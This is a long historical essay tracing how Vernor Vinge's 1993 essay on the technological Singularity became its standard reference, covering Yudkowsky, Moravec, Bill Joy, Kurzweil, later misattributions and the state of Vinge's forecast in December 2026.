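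### The Singularity Institute

Two years after calling it futile to discuss life after the Singularity, Yudkowsky wrote a page of guesses about it. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) credits the idea to Vinge in its first sentence. Yudkowsky let readers copy the page if they copied all of it, as Vinge had done with his essay.

By September 1998 he was also less confident about the outcome. He was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He wrote that he would be about as dedicated to the Singularity whether he put the probability of such outcomes at 0 or 90 per cent, since every earlier generation had died too, and some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. This is a strange conclusion, because if the result could be either wonderful or fatal,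 the obvious next question is whether anyone can influence it, as Vinge had asked in his abstract.

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* the next year (Yudkowsky, 2001). In it he asks whether creating a superhuman mind would help or harm the world. He describes a design for "Friendly" AI, meaning AI with benevolent goals, and discusses how an AI's psychology would probably differ from ours.

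Vinge had dismissed building rules into a machine because strict rules would make it less able, and competitors would then prefer more dangerous models. A machine whose goal was to help people might not need to be weaker than its rivals. Competition is harder to avoid, because someone would still have to finish the benevolent machine before anyone else finished a careless one.

On his website, Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete". The Institute, which had taken its name from Vinge's word, also changed its stated purpose. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and cites Vinge's essay only as one of the places where the idea was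 later called the Singularity.

### *The Spike* and *Robot*

Damien Broderick's *The Spike* came out in 1997, with a new edition in 2001. Broderick (2012) presents "the Spike" as his own name for Vinge's Singularity and cites works by Vinge from 1986 and 1993, presumably *Marooned in Realtime* and the essay. In that passage, he attributes the change to accelerating science and technology and doesn't mention superhuman minds. Stewart Brand and Max More had described the Singularity in much the same way.

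The 2001 edition of Broderick's *The Spike* also covered Yudkowsky, and a reading list copied into *You appear to be winning this round, so what's the problem?* includes nineteen pages on him from that edition. In 1998, Yudkowsky had wondered what would become of his little brother, who was growing up with a copy of *The Spike*.

Hans Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998) is a harder case, because Moravec had been forecasting intelligent machines for years before the symposium, and Vinge relied on him for an estimate of when computers would match the brain. In a passage of *Robot* that Bill Joy later quoted, Moravec compares people to the South American marsupials that died out when better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He writes that robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live, unless governments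 taxed the robots to support them. Moravec had described a similar retirement for humanity on the panel in Ohio, and he didn't need Vinge's essay to develop these ideas.

Moravec did connect the book and the essay on his website, where his copy of the essay is in a folder for the book's first chapter. His short mathematical note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), reduces the idea to two quantities, the world's knowledge *W* and the speed of its computers *V*. He assumes that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so with suitable units *V* = exp(*W*).

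- If people do the research at a steady pace, then d*W*/d*t* = 1. Knowledge grows steadily, *W* = *t*, and speed grows exponentially, *V* = exp(*t*). This is an ordinary Moore's law.
- If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so d*W*/d*t* = *V* = exp(*W*). Starting from *W* = 0 at time 0, the solution is *W* = −ln(1 − *t*) and *V* = 1/(1 − *t*). Both become infinite at *t* = 1.

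The infinity depends on the assumption that knowledge multiplies speed. If each unit of knowledge added a fixed amount to speed, computers doing their own research would produce only exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. Robin Hanson's objection that improvements get harder to find would also apply here. Moravec had also attached Vinge's name to the infinity, although Vinge had told his critics five months earlier that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

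### Bill Joy's article in *Wired*

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning by Bill Joy, the chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) feared that he might be helping to build the technology that would replace humanity. He mentions neither Vinge nor the Singularity, though the article must have reminded many readers of Vinge.

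Joy traces his worries to autumn 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined him and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument about whether people would become robots and whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil then gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most described people drifting into such dependence on machines that they could no longer turn them off. When he turned the page, he found that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it. Joy then read Moravec's *Robot* and reread K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

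Joy would not have learned much about Vinge from Kurzweil's book, which mentions the "Technological Singularity" in only one footnote, according to a magazine article, *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He could have come across Vinge elsewhere, for instance in *Wired*, which had printed Kelly's interview with Vinge in 1995, but nothing in Joy's article suggests that he had.

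Joy expected that by 2030, the last year in Vinge's range, computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. His greatest fear, however, was of things that copy themselves, such as engineered germs, molecular machines and robots, which could be dangerous without superhuman intelligence. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, they could keep spreading, and Joy thought that a small group with the right knowledge might one day be able to release one.

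Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up research too dangerous to pursue. Vinge had argued in 1993 that a ban only ensures that someone else gets the technology first. Joy did not address this argument, but he offered a counterexample. The United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, and international treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed.

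This shows that governments can sometimes give up a military advantage. But the Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty, and germ weapons never had a commercial market. Joy admitted that businesses would want the new technologies and that inspectors would have to monitor them on an unprecedented scale. Vinge's argument is strongest for technologies like these, where every advance brings somebody a profit.

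Others soon grouped Vinge's essay with Joy's article. *The End of the World*, a computer scientist's reading list on a University of Michigan website, puts the magazine text of Vinge's essay first, Joy's article second and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* further down. Its compiler thought computer scientists had a responsibility to be informed about such threats.

### Kurzweil's copy of the essay

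Kurzweil had invented a reading machine for the blind and worked on music synthesisers and speech recognition. In 2001 he was publishing articles about intelligent machines on a new website, KurzweilAI.net. The site republished Vinge's essay on 22 February and credited it in a headnote with having "introduced the idea" of the Singularity.

Kurzweil himself knew that the idea was older than the essay. That same week his site carried his summary of a book he was planning, *The Singularity Is Near*. His history of the word in that summary runs from John von Neumann in the 1950s through Good in the 1960s and *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986 to Vinge's 1993 paper for "a NASA-organized symposium". A subscriber named J. R. Molloy copied the summary to the Extropians' list on 24 February, in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, in case it disappeared from the net. Visitors to the site could therefore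 read both that the essay had introduced the idea and that three other people or books had come first.

Kurzweil's site used a third version of the essay, which seems to lie between the NASA and magazine texts. A later copy, Vinge (1993), *What is the Singularity?*, has the same wording. In it, the imagined prisoner is "locked in your home" and escapes through "helpful advice", and Charles Platt is source number 20. Kurzweil's readers therefore saw the passages on the willing slave, Good's maxim about inferiors and the warnings about networks, all of which the magazine had cut.

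The later copy omits the abstract, which is still on Vinge's own page. Its new title comes from the heading of the first section and drops the original's words about surviving in the post-human era. A new headnote quotes the phrase "the human era will be ended", although it no longer appears in the text below. The headnote also describes the essay as an academic paper from San Diego State University and does not mention NASA.

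By June 2002, according to Kurzweil, the site had about 400 articles by some seventy "big thinkers", including Vinge and Moravec, a free newsletter and discussion boards. Vinge was also becoming better known outside the site's readership. Hafner (2001) profiled him in *A Scientist's Art*, published in *The New York Times* in August of that year, and reported that he had long expected machines to surpass human intelligence soon. An Extropian copied the whole article to the group's mailing list so that others wouldn't have to register with the newspaper.

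### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil begins his argument with the evolution of life, much earlier than Vinge, who begins with the creation of a superhuman mind. He thinks evolution and technology both accelerate because each stage supplies the tools for making the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, so the rate of acceleration increases. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

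In Kurzweil's account, each method eventually reaches its limits and another takes over. Marc Millis had made the same point about S-curves in his introduction to the NASA proceedings, but he wrote that engineers had to look for the next curve, while Kurzweil assumed there would always be one.

Kurzweil's best evidence is a graph of 49 calculating machines, starting with those used in the 1890 United States census. He worked out how much computing speed each one offered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Computer makers had changed methods four times, from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then chips. He expected chips to reach their limits by 2019 and another method to continue the trend.

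His argument was weaker when he extended this to progress in general. He thought overall progress was doubling in speed every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years' worth at the 2001 rate. He seems to have counted each whole decade at the speed reached at its end, because a smooth curve with the same doubling time gives only about 15,000. The bigger difficulty is that overall progress, unlike computing speed, has no unit of measurement, so nobody knows how to compare the invention of the wheel with the invention of the web.

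For Kurzweil, the Singularity is the nearly vertical part of the growth curve. He says it will seem like a rupture in history to people living now, but that mathematically there is no break and growth always remains finite. He also imagines a version of Vinge's feedback in which a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and as fast as those of today, do a millennium's work in a year and use it to make themselves still more intelligent.

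Kurzweil disagreed with Vinge about what would follow superhuman machines. While writing his first book in the 1980s, he had found it hard to see past this "event horizon", the same image Brand used to introduce Vinge's essay. After thinking about it for twenty years, he believed people could say meaningful things about life beyond it. He expected most intelligence to be in machines, but thought civilisation would still be human because people would have merged with them. In an interview on the website Edge in March 2001, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as this merger.

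Kurzweil thinks anyone who chose to remain unenhanced would probably have superhuman minds as "transcendent servants", since looking after humans would take only a trivial part of the machines' capacity. That is a good reason to think the machines could do it, but not that they would want to. Vinge imagines a similar "willing slave" in his essay, but he calls it a dream and has just explained why he doesn't expect the rules behind it to work.

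### What Vinge and Kurzweil said to each other

Vinge and Kurzweil discussed their differences on 11 June 2002 in an online chat on the science-fiction website SCIFI.COM, later published as *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). The host, *Asimov's Science Fiction* editor Gardner Dozois, said Vinge needed no introduction to this audience and asked Kurzweil to introduce himself.

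Kurzweil expected a machine to match human intelligence, and then far exceed it, by 2029. He placed the Singularity later, in the mid-2040s. He compared the Singularity to a black hole, whose event horizon looks different from the inside. In his view, somebody who had merged with the technology could keep up and would notice no rupture.

Vinge agreed with much of this. He credited Moravec with the point that nobody riding the curve of improving intellect would see a singularity, but said the change could be "pretty unknowable" to people who still had only human minds. On this account, the two men were mostly describing the same event, Kurzweil for the people who would merge with the machines and Vinge for everyone else. Vinge did not repeat his 1998 doubt about whether someone so greatly enhanced would still be the same person. Kurzweil's promise that we can keep up is less comforting if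 they would not be.

Vinge and Kurzweil differed more clearly about speed and danger. Vinge still thought the second and third generations of superhuman minds might arrive within weeks. Kurzweil stressed that the new intelligence would come from our own civilisation, unlike an alien invasion. When Dozois said he hoped the first superhumans would be enhanced people, Vinge answered that humans had so much "baggage" that he was not sure whom to trust with the job.

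Vinge thought Kurzweil's transcendent servants were one of the more plausible scenarios, and a fairly happy one. Dozois asked why such superior beings would serve anyone. Vinge replied that people would have designed them to like us, an answer he had heard at a conference from Yudkowsky, whom Vinge's own stories had converted.

The chat's moderator asked Dozois and Vinge when fiction had first discussed the Singularity realistically. Vinge said he had used the term at an AI conference in 1982 and in *Omni* in 1983, and that he had tried to research the idea's history in the "1993 NASA essay". He evidently did not think the essay had introduced the idea.

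Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked the final question: what would they say to the first team about to create an enhanced human or a self-improving AI? Kurzweil suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge could not think of any surefire advice, but said that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in "hellish disasters". Joy had also named an arms race as perhaps the greatest risk.

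### Yudkowsky's complaint about Kurzweil

During the chat, Yudkowsky had also asked why the Singularity would not be felt until about 2040 if superhuman AI would arrive in 2029. Kurzweil replied that people would need time to build more such machines, improve them and combine them with nanotechnology. Four days later, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained to another mailing list that Kurzweil was using Vinge's word for "the ordinary progress of technology".

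Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil treated superhuman minds as just another product of industry, which would keep advancing at the same rate after making them. He had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, and Kurzweil had answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil's timeline went from one human brain's worth of computing for $1,000 to a thousand brains' worth a decade later. Ten annual doublings give almost exactly that result, so the timeline showed no change in the growth rate after machines became as intelligent as their designers.

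This criticism is partly unfair, since Kurzweil's thousand scientists do use their intelligence to increase it. He could also reply, as Damien Sullivan had in 1998, that designers already use computers to design better computers, so the curve includes the feedback. But human designers still think at human speed. If Kurzweil believed that machines would remove that limit in 2029, he needed to explain why the curve would not steepen.

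Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil left people with nothing to do. He thought Kurzweil treated any suggestion that someone's efforts could improve the Singularity as a weakness in his case, because it implied that without those efforts the Singularity might go badly or not happen at all. Vinge had taken a middle position in the essay. He thought the Singularity was inevitable if it was possible, but compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start in one direction or another.

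Even so, Yudkowsky considered Kurzweil's publicity a net benefit. He predicted that people who liked Kurzweil's "safe, sanitized" version would search for the word online and find the Singularity Institute.

### *The Singularity Is Near*

During the chat, Kurzweil had said that his book would be out early the next year, but it did not appear until September 2005. It gave the word "Singularity" its largest audience so far. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period in which change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, whereas Vinge had described an event that might take hours.

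Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* explains that he chose the year in which he expected machine intelligence to far exceed that of all humans combined, and that he did not count earlier advances. Vinge set a much lower threshold, a single mind more intelligent than a human. Kurzweil's own forecast puts that at around 2029, within the range Vinge gave in 1993. The apparent fifteen-year gap between their dates comes mainly from these different definitions.

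Kurzweil also adopted the word "singularitarian", which Yudkowsky had used for activists. In the book it means anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life, even if they haven't joined or built anything.

Vinge spoke at the Accelerating Change conference the same month. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* also began with growth curves, and described hardware progress as lying on top of the curves of individual technologies. He then asked what all that computing power would be for. He said the essential change was still the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

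Yudkowsky later sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Kurzweil represents accelerating change, Vinge represents the event horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and Good represents the intelligence explosion. The scheme is useful for telling arguments apart, but under it Vinge stands for only part of what his essay argued. In 1993 he had quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and given it as the reason the future would become so hard to predict.

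## Why this text and not another

By 2005, anyone who wanted to cite a source on the Singularity could choose I. J. Good's 1965 paper, Vinge's 1983 column in *Omni*, his novel *Marooned in Realtime* or several newer books, but many people chose the 1993 essay. Other texts had some of the same advantages and did less well, so comparing them with the essay helps show which advantages mattered.

### The column in *Omni*

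*Omni* was a glossy American magazine of popular science and fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Omni* reports that its circulation sometimes topped a million and peaked in 1988. *Whole Earth Review* sold about 35,000 copies. Vinge's column ran in January 1983 on *Omni*'s opinion page, "First Word". British readers probably saw it too, because the British edition had recently resumed carrying the same contents as the American one.

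The column already contains the essay's main idea. In a passage quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge writes that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and the world will then pass far beyond human understanding. He compares this change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The dictionary lists no earlier use of "singularity" in this sense.

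The column had more readers than the 1993 essay, but people now cite the essay. Vinge remembered the column as a 900-word piece, which left little room for the different routes to superhuman intelligence or for the history of the idea. In the passage that people quote from it, he gives no date more specific than "soon".

The column was also hard to find. *Omni* stopped printing after its Winter 1995 issue, and its website vanished in 1998. In May 2012, Danaylov (2012) published a scan of the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* and thanked Josh Calder for digging it out. That November, the post *OMNI Magazine Downloadable from Internet Archive* (2012) announced that readers could download the magazine. Vinge's 1993 essay had probably been free online for eighteen years by then.

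The column's wording did reach one important reader, Eliezer Yudkowsky, through Vinge's story collection. The phrase "a kind of singularity", which converted him when he read it there, is also in the column, so the collection apparently repeats the passage.

### Two other papers from Ohio

The NASA volume has eighteen other papers, with the same sponsor and on the same obscure microfiche. The best comparison is J. Storrs Hall's. *Utility fog* (Hall, 1993) proposes a material made of robots about 100 microns across, roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, that would link arms to form a solid object and then rearrange themselves into a different one. In a more popular version, *Utility Fog* (Hall, 1993), a reader tires of an avant-garde coffee table and has the robots turn it into a Queen Anne piece.

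In the io9 article *Why "utility fogs" could be the technology that changes the world*, Hall said he got the idea from trying to imagine a better seat belt, a foam that would fit itself around a passenger. He expected the fog to be at best as tough as balsa wood, because the robots would fill only about 3 per cent of the space. It could not imitate food, a flame or a drill bit. He thought the software would be harder to make than the robots. He expected utility fog in about 2030, and said he would be "profoundly disappointed" if it took longer than 2040.

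Hall's idea spread through many of the same channels as Vinge's. The Extropians printed a two-part article on it. Hall moderated the Usenet nanotechnology group sci.nanotech, so he could reach interested readers directly in a way Vinge could not. Khare (1999), in *More on Utility Fog*, forwarded a magazine publisher's account of the idea to a mailing list. Ray Kurzweil's website republished Hall's popular version in July 2001, less than five months after it republished Vinge's essay. io9 also finds the idea in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* and Warren Ellis's comic *Transmetropolitan*.

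People who write about utility fog, which could form furniture that changes shape, still go back to Hall, just as people who write about the Singularity go back to Vinge. The difference is mostly that more people came to care about the Singularity, because superhuman machines raise the question of whether humanity will survive.

Hans Moravec has two pieces in the volume. "Pigs in Cyberspace" also reached Usenet and the Extropians, and NASA printed "The Universal Robot" among the featured papers. Neither became a standard reference, perhaps because readers could cite Moravec's books instead, *Mind Children* from 1988 and later *Robot*. Vinge had no such book. His own list of his non-fiction includes only one earlier piece about the Singularity, the *Omni* column, so people who wanted to cite him on the subject had few alternatives to the essay unless they were willing to cite a novel.

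### NASA's name

If NASA's name had made the essay famous, people who recommended it would mention the agency, and the other symposium papers would have benefited too. People do mention the agency. *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) prints the essay under the title used in *Whole Earth Review* and mostly in that magazine's wording, but the credit line in Vinge's chapter names the NASA symposium and not the magazine.

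The other papers are a problem for this explanation. Hall had presented the idea in his article at the same meeting, but Kurzweil's site republished the article with only the description "Originally published 1993 by J. Storrs Hall". An editor who thought NASA's name would impress readers could have added it.

NASA's name probably gave the essay credibility with people who already wanted to take it seriously, because it made the forecast sound less like a novelist's invention. But there is no good example of an early reader who took up the idea because of the agency.

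### Brand's magazine

Evidence that *Whole Earth Review* helped spread the essay would come from readers who found it there and from copies that descend from the magazine's text. The Electronic Newsstand's file and the one on Moravec's site are such copies, since both have the magazine's wording. The SF Encyclopedia also gives the magazine as the place of publication, but testimony from ordinary subscribers is missing.

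The magazine cut the abstract, which contained the essay's best-known line, about the end of the human era, so that line must have spread some other way. The comparison with *Omni* also makes it unlikely that subscriber numbers were decisive. Stewart Brand may have helped more by getting Vinge to revise the paper and by putting it in a magazine that was willing to give articles away online.

### Free copying

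Dated copies from the years when the essay was gaining its reputation would be the best evidence for this explanation, but they are scarce. The printouts from Bangkok and elsewhere date from 2011 or later, by which time the essay was already well known.

Comparing the essay with its rivals provides better evidence of why it spread. Few people could have read the *Omni* column between the mid-1980s and 2012 unless they had kept the issue or had access to a good library. Readers had to buy or borrow *Marooned in Realtime*. The essay was free, and writers could link to it.

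Free copying also helped to spread NASA's name, because the usual headnote on the copies mentions the symposium before the magazine.

But Hall's article and Yudkowsky's pages were also free online. Free access explains why someone who was already interested would cite the essay instead of the column or the novel, but not why they were interested in the first place.

### What people quote

Perhaps the essay was easier to use than other texts. It has a memorable name for its subject, a stark abstract, and a forecast with dates, and it cites two distinguished predecessors. If these features mattered, they should appear in what other people wrote about it.

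*Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, an entry on the reference site History of Information, quotes the abstract's forecast and the range of 2005 to 2030. An anonymous archive of AI predictions also quotes the abstract. A journalist can quote either sentence without explaining the rest of the argument, and the dates give people a reason to return to the essay as each one passes.

Anyone who needed a short history of the idea could also take it from Vinge's essay. Vinge told *Locus* that he had tried to look at the idea's precursors, and he quotes John von Neumann and Good at some length. Kurzweil's 2001 history of the word "singularity" lists both men in the same order, followed by Vinge. Vinge also says what each predecessor had missed, which makes his own version look like the completed one.

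The *Omni* column also used the name and arguably had a better image, so these alone can't have made the essay the standard reference. The column lacked the essay's dates and history, but it was also much shorter and much harder to find, so comparing the two texts can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Vinge's reputation

This explanation has more direct testimony than any of the others, because several early readers said where they found the idea. Brand and Hal Finney found it in *Marooned in Realtime*, and Yudkowsky found it in the story collection. Vinge's reputation had also grown since the column. In 1983 he was the author of "True Names", and in 1993 he shared the Hugo Award for best novel. Later, the Strange Horizons interviewer apologised for opening with a question about the Singularity, because he knew that Vinge heard it in every interview.

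For years, readers who admired Vinge's novels cited a novel. Max More's glossary still credited one in 2001, and Brand's 1999 book cites the fiction. Vinge's reputation therefore explains why people thought of the Singularity as his, but not why they settled on the 1993 essay. Scholars and journalists may have preferred the essay because a novel is an awkward source for a forecast, since its author need not believe what the characters say.

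### Hindsight and the citation counts

Later popularisers may have chosen the essay from many similar texts after the subject became famous. If so, its reputation should have risen after Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005.

Yearly citation counts would be the best test, but only totals are available. *Vernor Vinge* (Rankless, 2026) uses data from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications, and counts only citations by papers that have themselves been cited. By this count, the essay has 65 citations, about two-fifths of the 156 for all of Vinge's listed works. His 2008 article "Signs of the singularity" comes next with 18, and the *Omni* column is not listed.

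These numbers are rough. Rankless lists some works twice and wrongly records Vinge's collected stories as published in *Medical Entomology and Zoology*. The column is missing from the database, but someone may well have cited it. Still, a few missing entries would probably not reverse the essay's large lead over the 2008 article.

Robin Hanson in 1998, Robert Bradbury in 2000 and Kurzweil's site in 2001 all wrongly treated the essay as the starting point, years before Kurzweil's 2005 book. Enthusiasts therefore chose the essay partly in hindsight, but before the general public had heard much about the subject.

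Kurzweil's fame did not always help Vinge. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an April 2011 *New Yorker* article that introduces the Singularity as something Raymond Kurzweil talks about "in accents both ominous and worshipful". The quoted passage does not mention Vinge. If only popularity had mattered, Kurzweil's book might have replaced Vinge's essay as the text to cite.

### How the essay became a classic

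More, whose own glossary had credited the novel, co-edited *The Transhumanist Reader: Classical and Contemporary Essays*. He thus helped put the essay into a scholarly anthology, with the same standing as work by academic philosophers and scientists.

That printing includes notes that Vinge added in 2003. He thought the failure to master complex software, which he had discussed with his critics in 1998, was the best argument against the Singularity, and that the original had left it out. He also distinguished hard takeoffs, in which he thought planning would be very difficult, from soft ones, in which it would be much easier. He said his 1993 comparison with an avalanche applied to hard takeoffs.

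The Moscow publisher AST has also issued the essay in the "Exclusive Classics" series, in a volume titled *Сингулярность* ("Singularity"). The volume includes the abstract and the annotated sources, so it follows the NASA text or something close to it. It also includes Vinge's 2007 talk on what might happen if the Singularity never comes.

The essay's thirtieth anniversary, in March 2023, came a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One online reviewer that year was surprised that the abstract was from 1993, because it could have come from a current argument about AI on social media. Vinge died in March 2024, and the obituary in *Locus* credited him with introducing the concept of the singularity. ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are* calls the essay "seminal".

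### Mistakes in the retelling

As the essay became better known, people began to credit it with things Vinge had written elsewhere. History of Information dates the *Omni* column to January 1993, ten years too late, which makes the column look like a preview and the symposium paper its "follow-up" two months later. The entry also gives the paper's title as "What is the Singularity?", which is its first section heading. At least one web copy uses that heading as its title, so the mistake may have come from such a copy.

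Other writers leave out the column. Afflictor, a blog, says that the 1993 essay "coined the word", and Ishaani Priyadarshini and Chase Cotton date the term to the same year in a 2021 paper on intelligence in cyberspace. This is a mistake, since Vinge's essay quotes von Neumann using "singularity" within its first few paragraphs.

Some readers also associate the column's black hole comparison with the 1993 essay, although neither the NASA text nor the magazine text mentions a black hole. The Russian popular-science site Naked Science, in *Что произойдет, если искусственный интеллект превзойдет человека?* ("What will happen if artificial intelligence surpasses humans?"), says that Vinge made the comparison in 1993. ArtsJournal describes it straight after the essay and puts the singularity at the edge of the black hole, although the column puts it at the centre. Readers evidently like the image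 and attach it to the text they know.

Even the reprint in *The Transhumanist Reader* makes the column harder to find. Vinge's reading list there cites it as "*Omni* 10 (January)", which makes 10 look like the volume number, but according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction it is the page number.

### Whether "founding statement" is the right description

There is a good case that the 1993 essay did not introduce the idea of the singularity. Vinge had already used the word, given the cause and claimed that the future would be unintelligible in his 1983 Omni column, and he had used the term on a panel in 1982. He never said the essay came first. Others have traced similar ideas much further back. John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" has machines that improve on their makers, and the scholar Mahendra Prasad argues that the Marquis de Condorcet described an intelligence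 explosion in the eighteenth century.

Vinge came to think that he owed more to Good than the essay shows. While preparing his 2003 notes, he reread Good's paper and found it more insightful than the passage he had quoted. Good had suggested that a partnership between people and machines might be a step towards the ultraintelligent machine, and had proposed chess teams of a human and a computer. Both ideas appear in the essay's section on Intelligence Amplification, which can look like Vinge's most original contribution.

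The essay did not found the organised movements either, since the Extropians and Yudkowsky had both taken the idea from Vinge's earlier work.

Since the late 1990s, writers have argued with Vinge's essay and sent newcomers to it. It can reasonably be called a founding text for that reason, even though it wasn't the first, but the phrase invites the mistake that Afflictor and others made. "Standard reference" describes the same role without implying that nobody had the idea before 1993.

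### The forecast in December 2026

Vinge makes more than one forecast in the essay. In the abstract, he says that people will have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. In the main text, he expects someone to actually create it in that time, but then says only that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In his 2003 notes, he still thought this range was reasonable.

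The archive of AI predictions marks the forecast as closed and incorrect because thirty years passed without superhuman intelligence. That verdict is fair for the sentence in the main text, but the archive doesn't account for the 2030 limit. It also quotes the sentence about "means", which is harder to judge. If somebody builds a superhuman machine in 2029 using methods and hardware that already existed in 2023, the abstract's prediction will have been correct.

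Some people think the Singularity has already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune* in November, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders believed the turning point had come. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in July, "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated its start to 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Altman, Musk and Hassabis lead organisations that build AI, so they know a great deal about it and have a commercial interest in how people see it.

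Not everyone who writes about the Singularity means what Vinge meant. Altman described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Kahn's article presents the Singularity as the point when AI drives change faster than people can keep up, which is very close to what a character says in Marc Stiegler's 1989 story in *Analog*. That could happen without any mind more intelligent than a human, whereas Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity.

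The evidence on that question is harder to interpret. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, and they have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They are already contributing to progress in these fields, including progress in AI. People disagree about whether this amounts to greater-than-human intelligence or to a set of extraordinary but uneven abilities, and about how quickly the second could lead to the first.

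In his 2003 notes, as in his 1998 replies, Vinge pointed to large software projects and biological methods of computing, so he would probably have looked at these. AI agents now take on substantial software jobs, and developers rely on neural networks. Both trends have moved in the direction he associated with a Singularity, though he did not say how far they would have to go.

He also expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it. If he was right, the lack of agreement in December 2026 is weak evidence either way. His forecast also has four more years to run.
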